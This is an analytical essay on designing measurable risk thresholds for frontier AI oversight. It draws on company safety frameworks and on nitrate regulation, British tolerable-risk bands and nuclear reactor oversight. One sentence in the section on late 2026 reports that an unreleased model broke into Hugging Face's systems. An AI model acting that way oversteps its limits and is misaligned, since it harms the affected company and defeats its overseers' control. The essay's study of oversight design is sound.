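# Setting measurable performance thresholds for frontier AI oversight

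## What a threshold does in an oversight regime

In safety oversight, a threshold is a value of a measurable quantity, set in advance, at which someone must act. Examples include a speed limit and the pollutant concentration at which a water company must warn its customers. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been publishing their own thresholds, and governments have begun to write some into law.

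*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can do many different tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under this definition, a model can stop being frontier AI when more capable models appear, even if it hasn't changed. A developer is the company that trains such a model. An evaluation tests what the model can do, or how well the protections around it hold up. These protections, called safeguards, include training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring how people use it, vetting customers, and protecting the model's files from theft. A safety framework is the developer's published document linking evaluation results to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual form as an "if-then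 commitment", in which the developer takes a predefined step if a model reaches a predefined capability.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large developers, supports setting thresholds in advance instead of deciding model by model, because safeguards against severe risks can take significant resources and lead time, and because decisions made without a predefined threshold tend to become ad hoc. Koessler and colleagues add that a company has strong incentives to argue, in hindsight, that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. They also note that once a threshold is set, the company is tempted to skew the measurement instead, because a low risk estimate lets it go ahead.

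### Five parts, and a well with nitrate in it

A number alone does very little; a working threshold system has five parts, all of which can be seen in drinking water regulation. Nitrate gets into wells from fertiliser, septic tanks and animal waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells operators of small water systems in its training slides, *Nitrate & Nitrite Rule for Transient Systems* (2026), that nitrate can cause a blood disorder in babies under six months that reduces the oxygen their blood can carry and is sometimes fatal.

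The *objective* is the outcome that the regime exists to secure, stated before anyone picks a number. For drinking water, the objective is that the water should make nobody ill, including the youngest. EPA turns this into a health goal, the highest level of a contaminant at which it expects no harm to anyone, with a margin for safety. EPA ignores cost and technical feasibility when it sets the goal, but considers both when it sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as water systems can feasibly get. *Drinking Water Contaminants*, an archived EPA table, lists 10 milligrams per litre as both the goal and the limit for nitrate.

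The *indicator* is an observable quantity that stands in for the objective. Counting sick babies would be more direct but would come too late, so operators send a laboratory a sample of water, taken where it enters the pipes after all treatment. The sample's nitrate level is a very good indicator. Several of the laboratory methods in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, can detect nitrate at 0.01 milligrams per litre, a thousandth of the limit. Operators round a result to a whole number before comparing it with the limit, so a reading of 10.4 counts as 10.

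A *threshold* is a value of the indicator at which a stated response falls due. The nitrate rule has one at 10 and another at half of that, and together they cut the scale into three *tiers*: below 5, from 5 to 10, and above 10. (Boundaries need care. EPA's *Nitrate Monitoring Requirements* (2008), a placard for operators, manages to put a result of exactly 10 in both of the upper tiers, with different instructions for each. Under the regulation only a result above the limit calls for the tougher response.)

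The *response rule* sets out who must do what in each tier. For example, the operator of a town water supply that draws on groundwater samples once a year while results stay below 5. After a single result of 5 or more, it must sample every quarter for at least a year. After a result above 10, it must take a second sample within 24 hours of learning the result, and the average of the two determines whether the system has broken the limit. Results of 11 and 13 average 12, which is a violation. eCFR's *Public Notification of Drinking Water Violations* then gives the operator 24 hours to warn everyone it serves and consult the regulator. EPA may also order a return to compliance, which can mean installing new treatment equipment or blending in cleaner water.

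At the middle tier, 5 milligrams, nobody is in danger, and the operator only has to measure more often, which costs very little. The safety margin between 5 and 10 lets the regulator find out whether the level is rising while there is still time to act.

The rule also covers missing evidence. An operator that fails to take the second sample in time must issue the same urgent warning as an operator with a confirmed violation. Otherwise, operators could most easily stay under a limit by no longer testing near it.

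### The same parts for a model that might help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help people break into computer systems. The objective would be something like keeping the extra harm from AI-assisted attacks below a level that society has agreed to bear, but no such level exists yet. The closest the law comes is to specify a size of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the California and New York statutes, which count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. This definition does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an event.

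As an indicator, the developer could count how many steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network the model completes by itself. Anterola and colleagues consider this simulation the best public stand-in for the autonomous attacks that company thresholds describe, but they warn that a score on it does not directly estimate success in real crime.

Company documents do contain thresholds, tiers and a response rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability. A model is High, roughly, if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated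 risks. For a Critical model, the same duty starts during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that it had put a model in the Critical tier for the first time, in September 2026. Some weeks earlier, it had written in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for the same model. Treating a model as above a threshold because nobody can show that it is below is a precautionary classification, similar to the missing-sample clause for nitrate.

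An oversight regime is weakest where it compares an indicator with a threshold. For nitrate, both are in milligrams per litre, so comparing them takes no judgement. OpenAI's definition of Critical uses words like "many" and "hardened" and doesn't specify how many of the 32 steps, or what result on any other test, would meet it, so somebody has to decide. The same difficulty arises in biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), every company threshold refers to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for would-be attackers and leaves developers to judge how much that is. The Forum recommends basing the decision on several evaluations together, but concedes that it is still unclear which combination would suffice.

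The two cases also differ in who performs each step. For nitrate, EPA sets the limit, a certified laboratory does the analysis and a public authority enforces the result. In the cyber case, a single company can write the threshold, choose and run the tests, place the model in a tier and judge whether its own response was adequate.

### What the number can be a number of

Thresholds for AI come in four main types, and they differ in how close they sit to the harm that people care about.

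A *risk threshold* limits the harm itself, as a combination of probability and severity. US aviation has a famous one, which Koessler and colleagues cite: failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest a form of words such as this: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is what everybody would like to know, and hardly anybody can measure it. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

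E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when it does. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with the model in the world and without it. Some invented figures make the point. If there are 10,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds and each success costs a million dollars, the expected harm is 100 million dollars a year. A model that raises the success rate to one in fifty adds another 100 million. The arithmetic is trivial, but the inputs are another matter. The estimate that Anterola and colleagues use for present worldwide harm from cybercrime is about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 billion to a trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to 16.6 billion. A risk threshold for one model would have to pick out a small difference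 against that background.

A *capability threshold* sets a limit on what a model can do, for example whether it can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers often frame it in terms of uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Testers can estimate uplift with experiments, but they cannot learn from the model alone how many people want to do harm, whether those people can get access, or how good the defences are. Koessler and colleagues think that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. Even so, capability thresholds were the most common kind in safety frameworks when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed the field in early 2025.

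A *compute threshold* applies to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, and a regulator can check the amount against records without testing the model. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so the error compounds. The error also grows over time, because better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with smaller training runs.

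The *safeguard threshold* differs in kind from the others because it sets a minimum level of protection and does not measure the danger. Where no feasible test can show that water is safe, EPA prescribes a "treatment technique", which is a procedure or a level of performance. For viruses in some groundwater systems, it requires "4-log" treatment, which means removing or inactivating 99.99 percent of them. An AI counterpart might require a filter to stop 999 out of every 1,000 attack-related requests from a team of skilled testers (the figure is again invented). The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in 2024, expressly allow companies to define thresholds by safeguards. Such a number is fairly easy to obtain and concerns something the developer controls. But its value depends on the testers, because human attackers, unlike viruses, can study a filter and work around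 it.

So the quantities closest to harm are the hardest to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose setting a risk threshold, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and letting the capability thresholds drive most decisions. Some developers take a middle course and define a threshold by an outcome, such as a particular attack that the model must not make possible. Anterola and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind states its cyber threshold in terms of added expected harm, while OpenAI states its High level in terms of ability, so the same model could be over OpenAI's threshold and still under Google DeepMind's.

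### Who falls under the rules, and when they must act

People who argue about AI thresholds often confuse two kinds. A *coverage threshold* determines who must follow the rules, and an *action threshold* determines when those already covered must do more.

Federal drinking water rules clearly separate the threshold for who is regulated from the limit on contaminants. The standards apply to any system with at least 15 connections or 25 regular users, regardless of how much nitrate is in the water. They therefore cover a clean city supply but not a farmhouse well with three times the nitrate limit, even if the water is dangerous for a baby in the house.

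Compute, the usual measure for deciding which AI models a regime covers, is easily mistaken for a measure of danger. The EU's act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold does not define how much risk is acceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites it alongside the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, from a since-revoked executive order. That order required less than the EU's act does, mainly notice and test results. Koessler and colleagues support both thresholds as first filters but reject compute as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

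The two kinds of threshold need different properties. A coverage threshold, which decides who gets tested, should be easy to check, hard to dispute and known early, ideally before the model exists. It can catch too many models, since a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that this is a real problem if large, harmless models overwhelm evaluators. An action threshold can hold up a release or stop a training run, so it needs to track the harm much more closely. The discovery that an enormous model is harmless is therefore a weak objection to a compute threshold used only for coverage, but a strong objection to one used for action. The possibility that a small, dangerous model will escape notice is a problem for both uses.

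Neither kind of threshold settles who may use a powerful model once it has been built. *MAIAM* finds this gap in both company frameworks and compute rules. For now, developers decide this themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 with a Critical rating, it offered the model only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

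### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Developers still set, and can change, most of the action thresholds that apply to them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from OpenAI, also cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold of the framework OpenAI was rewriting. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, with an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board reviewing the decisions.

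Outsiders have little basis for judging a rewritten framework, though there may be excellent reasons to rewrite one when models change this fast. If a company has never stated what its threshold is supposed to achieve, they can't easily tell a correction from a convenient loosening. Anterola and colleagues find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often rely on private tests that nobody else can check. They fear a race to the bottom, in which a developer with a stricter threshold comes under pressure to match a looser one.

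People outside the AI companies are starting to help choose thresholds. The EU and California already require safety frameworks by law, New York has passed its own act, outside evaluators are beginning to work inside the companies, and federal bills are on the way in the United States. Thresholds in a statute are much harder to revise than thresholds in a company document, so it is worth knowing how to choose them well. EPA asks what level of a contaminant would protect an infant before it asks what level a water system can afford to meet, while AI developers have mostly started with the capability and not stated how much harm is acceptable. To know whether that order matters in practice, we need evidence on whether regimes that set the objective first end up with thresholds that track harm better and that people dispute less.

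## Regulatory theory: why the objective comes before the number

Nobody seems to have tested properly whether regimes that settle the objective first do better. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004) summarise a Harvard workshop where regulators and researchers discussed performance standards, which fix a result and leave the method to the company. They asked the participants, searched the literature and wrote to an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing such standards with rules that prescribe the method. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still called the reasons for the approach largely theoretical. The case for setting the objective first therefore rests on argument, a few instructive mistakes, and methods of deriving thresholds, which still lack reliable inputs.

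### Three feet from the track

Performance standards date back at least to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid but let him choose how. Such standards can be loose or tight, as Coglianese and colleagues illustrate with plants growing beside a railway. A loose standard requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track.

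A three-foot rule is easier to obey and inspect, but the number means nothing without a purpose. If an inspector thinks the distance should be six feet, measuring more accurately won't settle the question. Somebody has to ask whether the rule is meant to prevent fires or to let drivers see a crossing, since the right distance for dry grass may be wrong for a tall hedge on a bend. People who want different things from the rule could keep disagreeing about the distance until they settle what it is for.

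The same confusion can arise over AI thresholds. Suppose one expert wants a cyber threshold at 16 steps of the 32-step simulated attack, and another wants it at 28 (both numbers are invented). They may disagree about how well the simulation predicts real attacks, and more testing could bring them together. But the first may be worried about gangs that extort money from hospitals, and the second only about attacks that could black out a country. Testing can't settle that disagreement, because it is about the objective. Writing the objective down first would at least show them whether they disagree about it or about the simulation.

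A clear objective would not stop people with opposed interests from arguing. The EPA has issued many performance standards for emissions, and both environmental groups and businesses have sued it over them, as Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017).

The better argument for objectives comes from standards that failed even though companies met them. American regulators once required manufacturers to sell medicines and hazardous household products in child-resistant containers. The companies complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open, and many left their aspirin bottles open after using them, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered both children and adults. Similarly, regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed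 turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

People could recognise these standards as failures only because they had an objective outside the test. If child resistance had been the whole purpose, an aspirin bottle left open would not have counted against the cap. But the correction took years, even though surely nobody doubted what the caps were for. An objective is of little use unless somebody checks results against it, and there are no results to check for a catastrophe that has never happened. Coglianese and colleagues report that performance standards cause fewer problems where inspectors can measure performance directly, as with smoke from a chimney, than where they must predict it, as with a reactor meltdown. For the worst AI risks, inspectors would plainly have to predict performance.

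### Can an objective be firm enough to bind anyone?

Every developer can endorse the objective "prevent catastrophe", but a regulator can't catch anyone violating it. This objection resembles an old debate in regulation about principles and rules, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies to frontier AI. A principle might require systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve the purpose, but they leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce.

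They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and then probably moving towards rules. They list the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules for it. Anyone who rejects some of these assumptions may have reason to want more rules from the start.

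This proposal depends mostly on close oversight, because a principle does not bind a company that is the only one interpreting it. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework without setting a limit on risk is closer to the approach Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation*, in which the government orders a firm to plan towards a public goal and lets it choose how. They find that this approach can work, based on cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. For AI, such a law leaves open how much risk the plan may accept.

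Objectives can be specific, however. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the illustrative objective of no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. "Damage" would still need a definition, and many readers may find 10 percent alarmingly high, but they can object to it because the figure is stated.

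### From a tolerated risk to a threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a three-step derivation that begins with defining the risk threshold. Besides setting a probability, the regulator or company has to decide which harms count, over what period, in what places and through what chain of causes. For example, American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total barely changed, but a launch whose danger comes almost entirely from debris is now allowed about three times as much risk.

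Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the threshold should usually be set on the absolute increase in that danger. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. The threshold also needs a defined baseline. If a company may count its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, it can argue that its own model adds little. Its competitors can do the same, so the total danger can grow while every company stays under the threshold.

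The second step is to build a risk model, a map of the routes by which a capability could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios, since they don't expect anyone to map every route. In the third step, analysts look for the level of capability at which the modelled risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the developer adds safeguards. This level becomes the capability threshold, and those safeguards become the required response.

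One advantage is that biological and cyber risks can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could achieve this, without any threshold. They want the derived value to inform the capability threshold, not determine it. A company may keep a threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if it has good reason to distrust them or if the capability brings substantial benefits. That seems right as long as the estimates are poor, but it is also a large loophole, since a company that wants to keep a threshold will usually find a reason to distrust an estimate. Publishing the estimate and the reason for departing from it would partly close the loophole.

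Campos and colleagues link capabilities and safeguards more closely. They start from a risk tolerance (another name for a risk threshold) and translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair sets one threshold for a "key risk indicator", usually a capability score, and another for a "key control indicator", a measure of how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the capability threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching safeguard threshold, or development stops until they do. Given any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold, the risk model determines the third. In practice, few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so developers mostly have to accept the safeguards they have and limit the model's capability.

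Their illustration, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60 percent, the developer must protect the model's files to a particular security level to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. To set the 60 percent threshold, they would survey experts in repeated rounds, asking, for instance, which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. This gives the benchmark score a stated real-world meaning, which ordinary benchmark scores lack. The developer can also treat a risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among kinds of risk.

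Most of this work can happen before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to ship. However, Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks is difficult with current methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company documents on similar criteria, gives one framework a score of 17 percent for turning its tolerance into indicators.

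### A derivation with invented numbers

Everything in this example is invented. A government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack with a certain weapon. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to try the attack with the model's help. Let T be the tolerated added risk, N the number of attempts, s the share of attempts in which safeguards deny the group any help, and u the gain in the chance of success for each remaining group. The condition is

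N × (1 − s) × u ≤ T

(With probabilities this small, adding them up gives very nearly the chance of at least one success.)

Without safeguards, the model may add at most 1 in 10,000 divided by 20, or 5 in 1,000,000, to each group's chance. If safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts, only two groups get help, and the allowance rises to 5 in 100,000. Campos and colleagues also intend the calculation to be used in reverse. If tests suggest that the model adds 5 in 10,000 to each group's chance, the safeguards must stop 99 percent of attempts.

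Now suppose that the analysts were wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten, in either direction.

| Attempts per year | Allowed gain per attempt, no safeguards | Allowed gain per attempt, safeguards stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 200 | 5 in 10,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of groups changes the threshold tenfold. If 200 groups try instead of 20, a developer whose safeguards stop 90 percent of them faces the same threshold that the original calculation set for a developer with no safeguards. The model that needed safeguards to stop 99 percent of attempts now needs them to stop 99.9 percent.

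The allowance is also far too small to measure directly. Even if nobody could succeed without the model, testers would have to see about 600,000 assisted attempts fail in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance of success was below 5 in 1,000,000. So they have to break the attack into stages. Suppose there are five, and a group has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each, which gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance overall. A model that raises the chance at one stage from 10 to 15 percent adds 5 in 1,000,000 to the overall chance. An experiment with several hundred people in each arm could detect that increase at a single stage, so the increase could serve as a capability threshold.

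But the conversion depends on the group's chances at the other four stages. If each is really 20 percent, the same rise at the one stage adds 80 in 1,000,000, which is sixteen times the allowance. The example also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next, which is unlikely for a group with real talent.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of the reasons for doubting risk estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, rare events are hard to estimate in any field, and the uncertainty gives a skewed estimate a "veneer of plausibility". A participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe called a milder form of skewing "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company reads its own model in the most flattering way without quite lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that no one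 person can steer the total, and bringing in outside assessors.

Other workshop participants replied that formal risk models are most useful when data is scarce, because an agency has to deal with the uncertainty anyway. A rule that prescribes a method can be a "fig leaf" that hides the same uncertainty. A developer that picks a capability threshold by instinct is also making an unstated assumption about the number of attackers.

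That reply justifies doing the derivation, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. If two inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the threshold could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. With inputs like these, a derived threshold is at best accurate to within an order of magnitude, and whoever sets it should use a pessimistic estimate of the number of attackers. The derivation is more dependable for showing which input matters most and who can supply it. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors. In the example, the company can estimate the gain per attempt and the share of attempts its safeguards stop, but it has little idea whether 2 groups or 200 are trying.

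### Who chooses the tolerated risk, and how

The 1 in 10,000 in the example is arbitrary, and no risk model could have produced it. Koessler and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, would have regulators decide how much risk to tolerate, because most of the people who bear the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. Campos and colleagues add that the process should be democratically legitimate. Until a regulator acts, they want developers to consult the public and publish their own tolerance. A developer that won't state a tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

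Britain has done this in public for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, first published a document on tolerable risk in 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, had recommended it. Some people thought that discussing such figures would only provoke objections to things that didn't really bother anyone. HSE answered that many people were bothered and ought to have an accurate account.

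HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risk into three bands. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for workers, except in fairly exceptional groups. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Barring exceptional reasons, no benefit can justify an activity in the unacceptable band. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable for both groups. In the tolerable band between these limits, the activity may continue if the operator keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

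The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE adds that the company's ability to pay doesn't count, and that the greater the risk, the more a company should spend to reduce it.

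HSE has no formula for "gross", but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, gave inspectors of major chemical sites some figures. It valued preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and let the cost of a measure reach a multiple of its benefit that started at 1 and rose with the risk, perhaps to 10. If a new valve would prevent one expected death over its lifetime, the operator of a fairly safe plant might refuse to spend more than £1.65 million on it, while the operator of a plant close to the unacceptable band might have to spend up to £16.5 million.

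The British scheme uses cost-benefit analysis only within limits. HSE points out that comparing costs with benefits puts no upper bound on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify anything. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could use such a calculation to defend a serious chance of disaster. The scheme's upper limit prevents this by giving every individual a minimum of protection, whatever others stand to gain. The benefits of AI are also hard to value. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, and object that a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in revenue.

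HSE says of the British limits that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate for construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In everyday cases operators and inspectors seldom calculate the risk. They ask whether the operator follows good practice, which already reflects earlier judgements about risk and cost. Public concern can also override the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. AI has much less established good practice, so its regulators would have to rely more on explicit figures than Britain does.

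HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. A single industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more. The California and New York AI statutes set no such probability for their own 50-casualty catastrophes. HSE warns against applying its limit to other kinds of hazard, because it may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Accepted limits also differ by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

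### Provisional numbers

The history of the 1 in 5,000 limit complicates the view that the objective must come first. HSE based the limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Analysts estimated the danger to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then turned that judgement into a general criterion. The ministers had a site and an estimate to consider before anyone had a limit. People often learn what they want by looking at measurements, and regulators learned this less pleasantly from the medicine containers.

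So it would be a mistake to hold back every threshold until society agrees on a tolerated risk, which might never happen. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. Koessler and colleagues similarly conclude that discussion should start early because the question is difficult. Companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not anybody has agreed to it.

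A middle course is to put a provisional number into force now, publish the objective and derivation behind it, and set a date to recalculate it. This fits the "learn-as-you-go" approach that one workshop participant suggested to Coglianese and colleagues, and the gradual move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend. HSE also reviews its decisions after a suitable interval, because knowledge, technology and public expectations change.

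How well recalibration works depends on the input. In the invented example, safeguards stop 90 percent of 20 attempts, and the allowance is 5 in 100,000. After a year, better intelligence suggests 60 attempts, and new tests suggest that improved safeguards stop 97 percent. Fewer than two groups now get help, and the allowance rises to about 5.6 in 100,000. The threshold can stay roughly where it was, and outsiders can see why. If the company had proposed 5 in 10,000 instead, it would have had to show that some input had changed about tenfold or openly ask for permission to run more risk.

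Some inputs will improve faster than others, though. A developer's logs record only the attempts that its safeguards caught, so the 97 percent has to come from skilled testers, who may be better or worse than real attackers. Experiments can refine the estimate of the gain at each stage, and near misses and small incidents can help estimate the number of attempts. But a year without a catastrophe is very likely whether the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, so it barely helps distinguish between them. Data also can't determine how much risk people ought to tolerate.

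A provisional threshold may also become permanent. Coglianese and colleagues observe that non-binding codes of practice sometimes turn into the prescriptive rules that performance standards were meant to replace. A company that has built its safeguards around one threshold will also resist a stricter one. A review date offers weak protection if the company can rewrite the document that sets it. It would be safer to have someone outside the company conduct the review and to let new evidence trigger it early. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their evaluations at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion, and reviews of the threshold could follow the same schedule. The old threshold should stay in force until a review is complete, since a developer with a new model waiting for release would otherwise gain from every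 delay.

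## The record of nuclear reactor oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Since 2000 it has graded them with the Reactor Oversight Process, which uses thresholds to assign ratings in four colours. The staff who designed it worked from a safety objective to specific thresholds. They published their reasons for most of the thresholds, though some of those reasons are rather weak, so outsiders can check how much of each came from the objective.

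### What the colours replaced

NRC's *ROP Framework*, the agency's current account of the Reactor Oversight Process, describes three overlapping reviews that preceded the process. Every 12 to 24 months, staff gave each plant a numerical rating for operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Every six months, they reviewed recent events and inspection findings to plan further inspections. Twice a year, senior managers met to discuss plants in decline and put the worrying ones on a watch list. The managers also formally recognized superior plants, according to NRC (1999).

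The ratings ran from 1 to 3. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, writes in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the ratings lost their credibility in March 1996, when *TIME* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover.

The NRC's own staff had similar complaints. In *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Travers (1999) told the agency's commissioners that the existing processes were "overly subjective" and that the NRC's actions were sometimes neither understandable nor predictable. The reviews also duplicated one another and didn't always focus on what mattered most for safety.

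The staff's first attempt at a repair, in March 1998, kept the old judgements and added a scoring system. Inspectors would score each finding for its safety significance, and the totals would determine whether a plant was rated green, yellow or red. The commissioners had doubts about the scoring, the colours and the weight given to enforcement. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed measuring plants with objective indicators. Its thresholds would divide performance into three bands: one where the utility deals with a problem itself, one where the regulator steps in, and one where performance is unacceptable.

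The final design closely resembles the industry's proposal, and it also brought back the colours. Industry groups sent 19 of the 26 responses to the public consultation. In *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*, Lochbaum commended the NRC staff for comprehensive and thorough recommendations, even though the process could look like a regulator letting companies write their own test.

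The commissioners abolished both the watch list and the recognition of superior plants in April 1999 (Vietti-Cook, 1999, *Staff Requirements*). A pilot followed, and the NRC proposed to start the new process at every commercial plant on 2 April 2000 (NRC, 2000).

### From the mission down to something countable

The top level of the hierarchy is the NRC's mission, which is to adequately protect public health and safety while civilian reactors operate. The next level has three strategic areas: reactor safety, radiation safety, and safeguards against sabotage and theft. These areas are divided into seven "cornerstones", and Travers argued that a plant's acceptable performance in all seven gives reasonable assurance that the mission is being met.

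The four cornerstones of reactor safety follow the course of an accident. First, something upsets the plant, such as a loss of outside power (initiating events). Then the emergency systems fail to cope (mitigating systems). Then the metal around the fuel, the coolant system and the containment building all give way (barrier integrity). Finally, the emergency plan has to protect people nearby (emergency preparedness). A disaster requires failures at successive stages, so the NRC can look for weakness at each stage long before anyone is hurt. Two more cornerstones cover the radiation that the public and workers receive in routine operation, and the seventh covers physical protection.

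For each cornerstone, the staff wrote down the result they wanted, asked what they would have to measure to know whether a plant was achieving it, and then looked for an indicator. The indicator had to be objective and verifiable, encourage sensible behaviour, and leave time to correct a problem before it endangered the public. Where they found none, they assigned the area to inspectors. If an indicator covered only part of an area, inspectors would cover the rest, and if it covered everything, they would only check the utility's figures.

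This division of labour is efficient, but it makes a bad indicator more harmful. Areas that an indicator seems to cover get less inspection, so fewer people are there to notice a problem it misses.

The 1999 design had twenty indicators. The current list has sixteen, plus some for security, which the NRC keeps from the public to avoid helping an attacker. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, the utilities collect the data and report it every quarter, following a guideline that the NRC and NEI produce jointly. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every plant to check on the utilities.

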